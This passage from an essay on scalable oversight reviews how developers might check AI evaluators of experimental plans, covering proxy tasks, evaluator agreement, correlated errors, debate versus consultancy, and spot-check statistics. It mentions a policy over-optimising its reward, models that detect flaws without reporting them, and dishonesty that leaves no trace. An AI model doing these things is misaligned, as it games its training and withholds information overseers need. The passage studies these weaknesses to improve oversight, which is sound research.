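Ye and Benton restrict their claim to cases where an expert can judge any single output well but has time for only a few, and their experiments don't address criteria that experts cannot judge. Recovering 100% of the gap means reaching the ceiling, where the policy satisfies the expert as well as if the expert had scored everything. If Opus 4.5, the expert in these experiments, tends to miss that a plan's measurements couldn't detect the effect, the ceiling includes that mistake too, and fresh critiques will teach the evaluator to reproduce it more closely. Nobody ran the planned experiments to see whether the high-scoring plans worked.

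A policy can over-optimise even the expert's score. When Ye and Benton trained directly on it for longer, the policy began to produce nearly the same output every time, and they had to decide by hand when to stop training.

The study is also limited to two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and its expert is a language model, which is more consistent than a person would be. Even "scarce" feedback would be a lot of work for people. The small-batch fine-tuning runs began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 per round. If a specialist needed an hour to critique each plan, the first batch alone would take about 18 months of full-time work.

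The method looks most useful for routine experimental plans, which specialists can judge well given enough time. It might extend to harder plans if specialists first had help judging them, for example from a model that checked the statistics. The loop could then extend their better judgments to many more plans. More critiques would help less with honesty, which specialists can't judge from the text alone.

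## How can anyone tell whether the extension worked?

When specialists misjudge ambitious plans, a developer can't test her evaluator on those plans by comparing its scores with their verdicts. She has to test it on something else and then argue that the result applies to the plans.

### Training proxies and true tasks

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which the developer cares about, from the training proxy, an easier task that she trains the model on. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model that learns the proxy may learn a lot about what drives model behaviour, but if the existing tests measure honesty badly, it learns to predict inaccurate results.

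For the experimental plans, the true task is to score forty-page plans for soundness. Suppose the proxy is to pick the sounder of two short, routine plans. The developer then needs three claims to be true:

1. Success on the proxy indicates success on the true task. This fails if, for example, the evaluator only checks for a control condition, which may be enough to sort routine plans but not ambitious ones.
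2. The connection between the two tasks survives the move from training to use. A policy that trains on the scores will start to write ambitious plans with new kinds of flaw, and skill with routine plans may no longer indicate skill with those.
3. The evaluator's performance also survives the move. It might get worse even at routine plans once the policy writes them differently.

Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the last two claims, because a developer can keep training on data from actual use. This training helps with the third claim if specialists can label the new routine plans. It helps much less with the second, which concerns ambitious plans that specialists can't label reliably.

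There are two ways to validate a proxy. Researchers could learn to predict generalisation so well that nobody needs to evaluate the true task, or they could find a better way to evaluate it. The available tests attempt the second, and each relies on an assumption to make up for the missing labels:

| Test | Main assumption |
| --- | --- |
| Withhold expert labels from weaker raters | Improving on weaker raters resembles improving on experts |
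| Use finished research | The outcome settled the question, and the model hasn't seen it |
| Use similar shifts with known answers | The tested shift resembles the real one |
| Compare different evaluators | They make different mistakes |
| Have assisted raters check a sample | They notice a known share of each kind of fault |

Sandwiching, which withholds expert labels, has a weakness as a guide to ambitious plans. Experts have usually written down how to avoid novices' mistakes, so a language model may have seen the corrections in pretraining. If all the experts share a mistake, their writing presents it as correct.

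Tests such as GENIES change the task in a known way, so they are useful only to the extent that this change resembles the real one. The developer would want a test that changes the length, subject and typical flaws of the plans together. Passing it would still be weak evidence about flaws that the test left out.

### Research that is already finished

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing a model on research problems that people solved after its training data ends. Before the problems were solved, specialists would have had to guess the results, but the developer can now look them up.

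*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) includes a small test on unpublished work. It used 35 ideas for prompting language models, about half from a model and half from human experts. Researchers spent an average of 103.4 hours carrying out each idea and compared it with a baseline. The prediction system correctly picked whether the idea or the baseline did better in 63.6% of the 33 pairs that weren't ties.

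The system made 21 correct predictions, an accuracy of 64%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 78%, so the system may have done no better than guessing. The test would need about 100 ideas and more than 10,000 hours of expert work to have a good chance of distinguishing 64% accuracy from guessing.

An experiment's result also doesn't establish whether its plan was sound, because a sound experiment can show that an idea fails and an unsound one can make it appear to succeed. To test judgments of soundness, the developer would need old plans whose flaws were discovered later, for example when other researchers couldn't replicate the result.

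*ForeSci* (2026) describes a test that needs no new experiments because it uses later papers as the answer key. A model sees only the literature up to a cutoff date, then makes research decisions such as ranking possible directions. But the later papers show what researchers did next, which may not be what they should have done. For example, a test like this with a cutoff in 1880 might have rewarded proposals to study the aether.

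The results may also be in a model's training data. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) recommends recording the model's weights, prompts, inputs and forecasts before anyone collects the target papers, then grading the forecasts by rules fixed in advance, though it didn't do this itself. The developer could record her evaluator's scores for a few dozen plans, have people run the experiments, and compare the scores with the results. This would be slow, and it would not work for honesty, because the result of an experiment doesn't show what the model believed when it wrote the plan.

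### Agreement between evaluators

Another kind of test needs few or no correct answers. If two differently built models give the same verdict, it is perhaps more likely to be right. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a version of this in which one model answers a question and a second model reads the answer. They measure how improbable the second model finds it:

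$$\text{surprise} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_t$ is the probability the second model gives to token $t$. The surprise is 2 if every token gets a probability of 0.5, and 100 if every token gets 0.01. In one example, a Llama model answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and a Qwen model gave "1942" a low probability.

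On the exam questions in MMLU, surprise distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, the figures were only 0.62 and 0.58. On MMLU, pairs of similar-sized models from different families did as well as pairs with a large gap in ability, so the second model didn't have to be stronger.

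The method can also do worse than guessing. When a Qwen model read a Mistral model's answers to trivia questions, the AUC was 0.42. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to failures that the two models share. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the probabilities that the Mistral model assigned to its own answers gave an even lower AUC, 0.30, without a second model. The wording of the answers may also have mattered. Wording would be a serious problem for forty-page plans, since a second model could assign a low probability to a sound plan just because it would have worded the plan differently.

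Combining many evaluators can work better. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 responses to each question in four mathematics and exam benchmarks. The paper's method, Weaver, uses 33 reward models and prompted language models to choose among the responses.

| Response chosen | Average accuracy, % |
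| --- | --- |
| First one written | 68.4 |
| Highest average score from ten leading reward models | 69.1 |
| Most common answer | 72.2 |
| Weaver's choice | 87.7 |
| A correct one whenever there is one | 91.9 |

Weaver gives more weight to the evaluators it estimates to be more accurate. The gap in the table is larger than the benefit of the weights, because the plain average uses a different set of evaluators. When both methods used the same evaluators, weighting beat the plain average by 2.4 to 10.1 points.

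Weaver uses correct labels for only about 1% of the questions, and infers each evaluator's accuracy mainly from how often it agrees with the others. A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose half of the responses are correct, and evaluator $i$ judges right and wrong responses equally well, with accuracy $a_i$. If the evaluators' errors are independent, evaluators $i$ and $j$ agree with probability

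$$A_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)$$

Suppose evaluators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of responses, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. That gives three equations with three unknowns, and the solution is that the evaluators are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. (Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% fit equally well, so the developer must also assume that the evaluators do better than chance.)

### When evaluators share mistakes

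The calculation goes badly wrong if the errors aren't independent. Suppose all three evaluators are right 70% of the time, but evaluators 1 and 2 always make the same mistakes. They agree with each other on every response, and each agrees with evaluator 3 on 58%. The same equations give evaluators 1 and 2 an accuracy of 100% and evaluator 3 an accuracy of 58%. The developer would put nearly all her trust in evaluators 1 and 2 and mostly ignore evaluator 3, the only one that could have revealed their shared mistakes.

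Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added evaluator helped less than the one before, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard examples. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models did this substantially more often when both were accurate or when they shared a developer or architecture. Replacing weak evaluators with more accurate ones may therefore make agreement among evaluators less informative.

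*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions. If $n$ evaluators have equally large errors with correlation $r$, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent evaluators would. With $n=3$ and $r=0.77$, that is about 1.2 evaluators. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, and a correlation of 0.2 would make three people worth about 2.1. That comparison is rough, because the human figures come from other work. Some correlation is also unavoidable in forecasting, since an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

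Disagreement is more useful, because when two evaluators give opposite verdicts, at least one is wrong. The developer could use disagreements to decide which plans specialists should read first.

### Critiques and debate as checks

In an early test of assisted checking, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to write summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw. Other people then looked for problems in the summaries, with or without eight critiques written by a model. They found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The critiques did help, since people's criticisms were about as likely to be valid with them as without them (71% and 73%), but even with the critiques people missed more than half of the planted flaws.

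Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models detected flaws they didn't point out, and this problem didn't clearly lessen in larger models. A developer therefore can't treat a lack of criticism as evidence that a plan is sound, or even that the model detected no flaws in it.

In debate, the judge hears an argument for each side. Debate is often compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer that may be wrong, and the judge can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

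How well judges do with current models can be a misleading measure of such a protocol. If a judge simply believed a model that usually tells the truth, the judge would usually be right, although nobody had checked anything. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The version of their score used in the results simplifies to

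$$2\,(p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}})$$

where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge gives the true answer when the model argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability the judge gives the false answer when the model argues for that. The maximum is 2. Debate scored about 1.39, a judge with no help 1.24, and consultancy only 0.33. In probabilities, telling the truth gained the model about 69 points under debate but only 17 under consultancy.

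The experiment used 100 GSM8K questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so debate's small lead over giving the judge no help is uncertain. Consultancy's poor result is more striking, because it suggests that a developer who let her checkers question the model that wrote the plan could make their checks worse. The benchmark's score can't be calculated without correct answers, so she could use it to choose a protocol but not to test that protocol on plans nobody can judge.

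### Results with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with people. Across five experiments, 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, with three short turns per side.

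| Method | Correct before, % | Correct after, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate, then votes weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

The evidence that debate is a viable path to human oversight is weaker than Carro and colleagues conclude, although the improvement from debate was statistically significant. The percentages match a group of 92 people, which is too few to distinguish 57.6% from the 50% expected from guessing. Because the group started below 50%, even random answers after the debate would have raised its average. The difference of about nine points between the final debate and consultancy results could also be due to chance.

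Weighted voting did clearly better than chance. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not help. Confidence was also informative, since judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time. A developer could use only these confident verdicts, but people can be confident about a mistake they all share.

When language models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. It appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop was not quite statistically significant. Using seven model judges instead of three did not significantly improve accuracy under any method. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, those in the minority tended to give up right answers more often than wrong ones.

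Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much help checkers should get (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). People and an AI fact-checker judged whether the same 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority judgment among people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

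For these difficult sentences, Jain and colleagues showed people different parts of the AI's work. Seeing only search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further when the AI was right, but reduced it below the unaided level when the AI was wrong. A specialist checking a plan may therefore do better with the relevant sources than with a model's opinion of the plan.

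Overall accuracy was 91.3% when people with this evidence rated the least certain sentences and the AI rated the rest, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. Practice may explain some of this gain, because the assisted ratings came later and could include people from the earlier rounds. In a final round with experienced raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

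Neither study shows how these methods would work with models far more capable than the checkers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best, but success fell in every game as the supervised system grew stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that models work together to reduce their disagreement to a few points that a weaker judge can check. This would help with a dispute about sample size, but not with a flaw that neither model raises.

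### What 300 clean checks can show

Suppose the developer draws 300 plans at random from those her evaluator rated as sound, and specialists find no fault in any of them. If a share $q$ of the plans rated as sound is faulty and the specialists notice every fault, the probability of this result is $(1-q)^{300}$. Setting this probability to 5% gives $q \approx 0.01$, so she can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the plans rated as sound are faulty.

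If the specialists notice only a share $d$ of the faults, the probability becomes $(1-dq)^{300}$, and the limit rises to about $0.01/d$:

| Share of faults noticed | 95% upper limit on the fault rate |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 45% (planted flaws, with critiques) | 2.2% |
| 27% (planted flaws, without critiques) | 3.7% |
| 0% | none |

The middle rows, with and without critiques, use Saunders and colleagues' detection rates for summaries, which are far easier to check than plans.

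*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* separates two reasons a checker can miss a fault. The check may let a false claim pass, or the person may carry it out wrongly. If a check misses 20% of faults even when done properly, and people do it wrongly 10% of the time and then catch no faults, then $d = 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ and the limit is about 1.4%.

The sample also has to come from the plans the developer will use, because keeping only the highest-scoring ones makes overrated faults more common. She would need a new sample after further training. At a week per plan, 300 checks would take one specialist about six years.

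To estimate $d$, the developer could plant faults in some plans and count how many the specialists find. But this measures detection only for the kinds of fault she thought to plant. Suppose the specialists notice 90% of missing control conditions but never notice that a measurement couldn't detect the effect. Then 300 clean checks put the rate of missing controls below about 1.1%, but the checks would also be clean if every plan had the measurement fault. Nor can they bound the rate of dishonesty that leaves no trace in the text.
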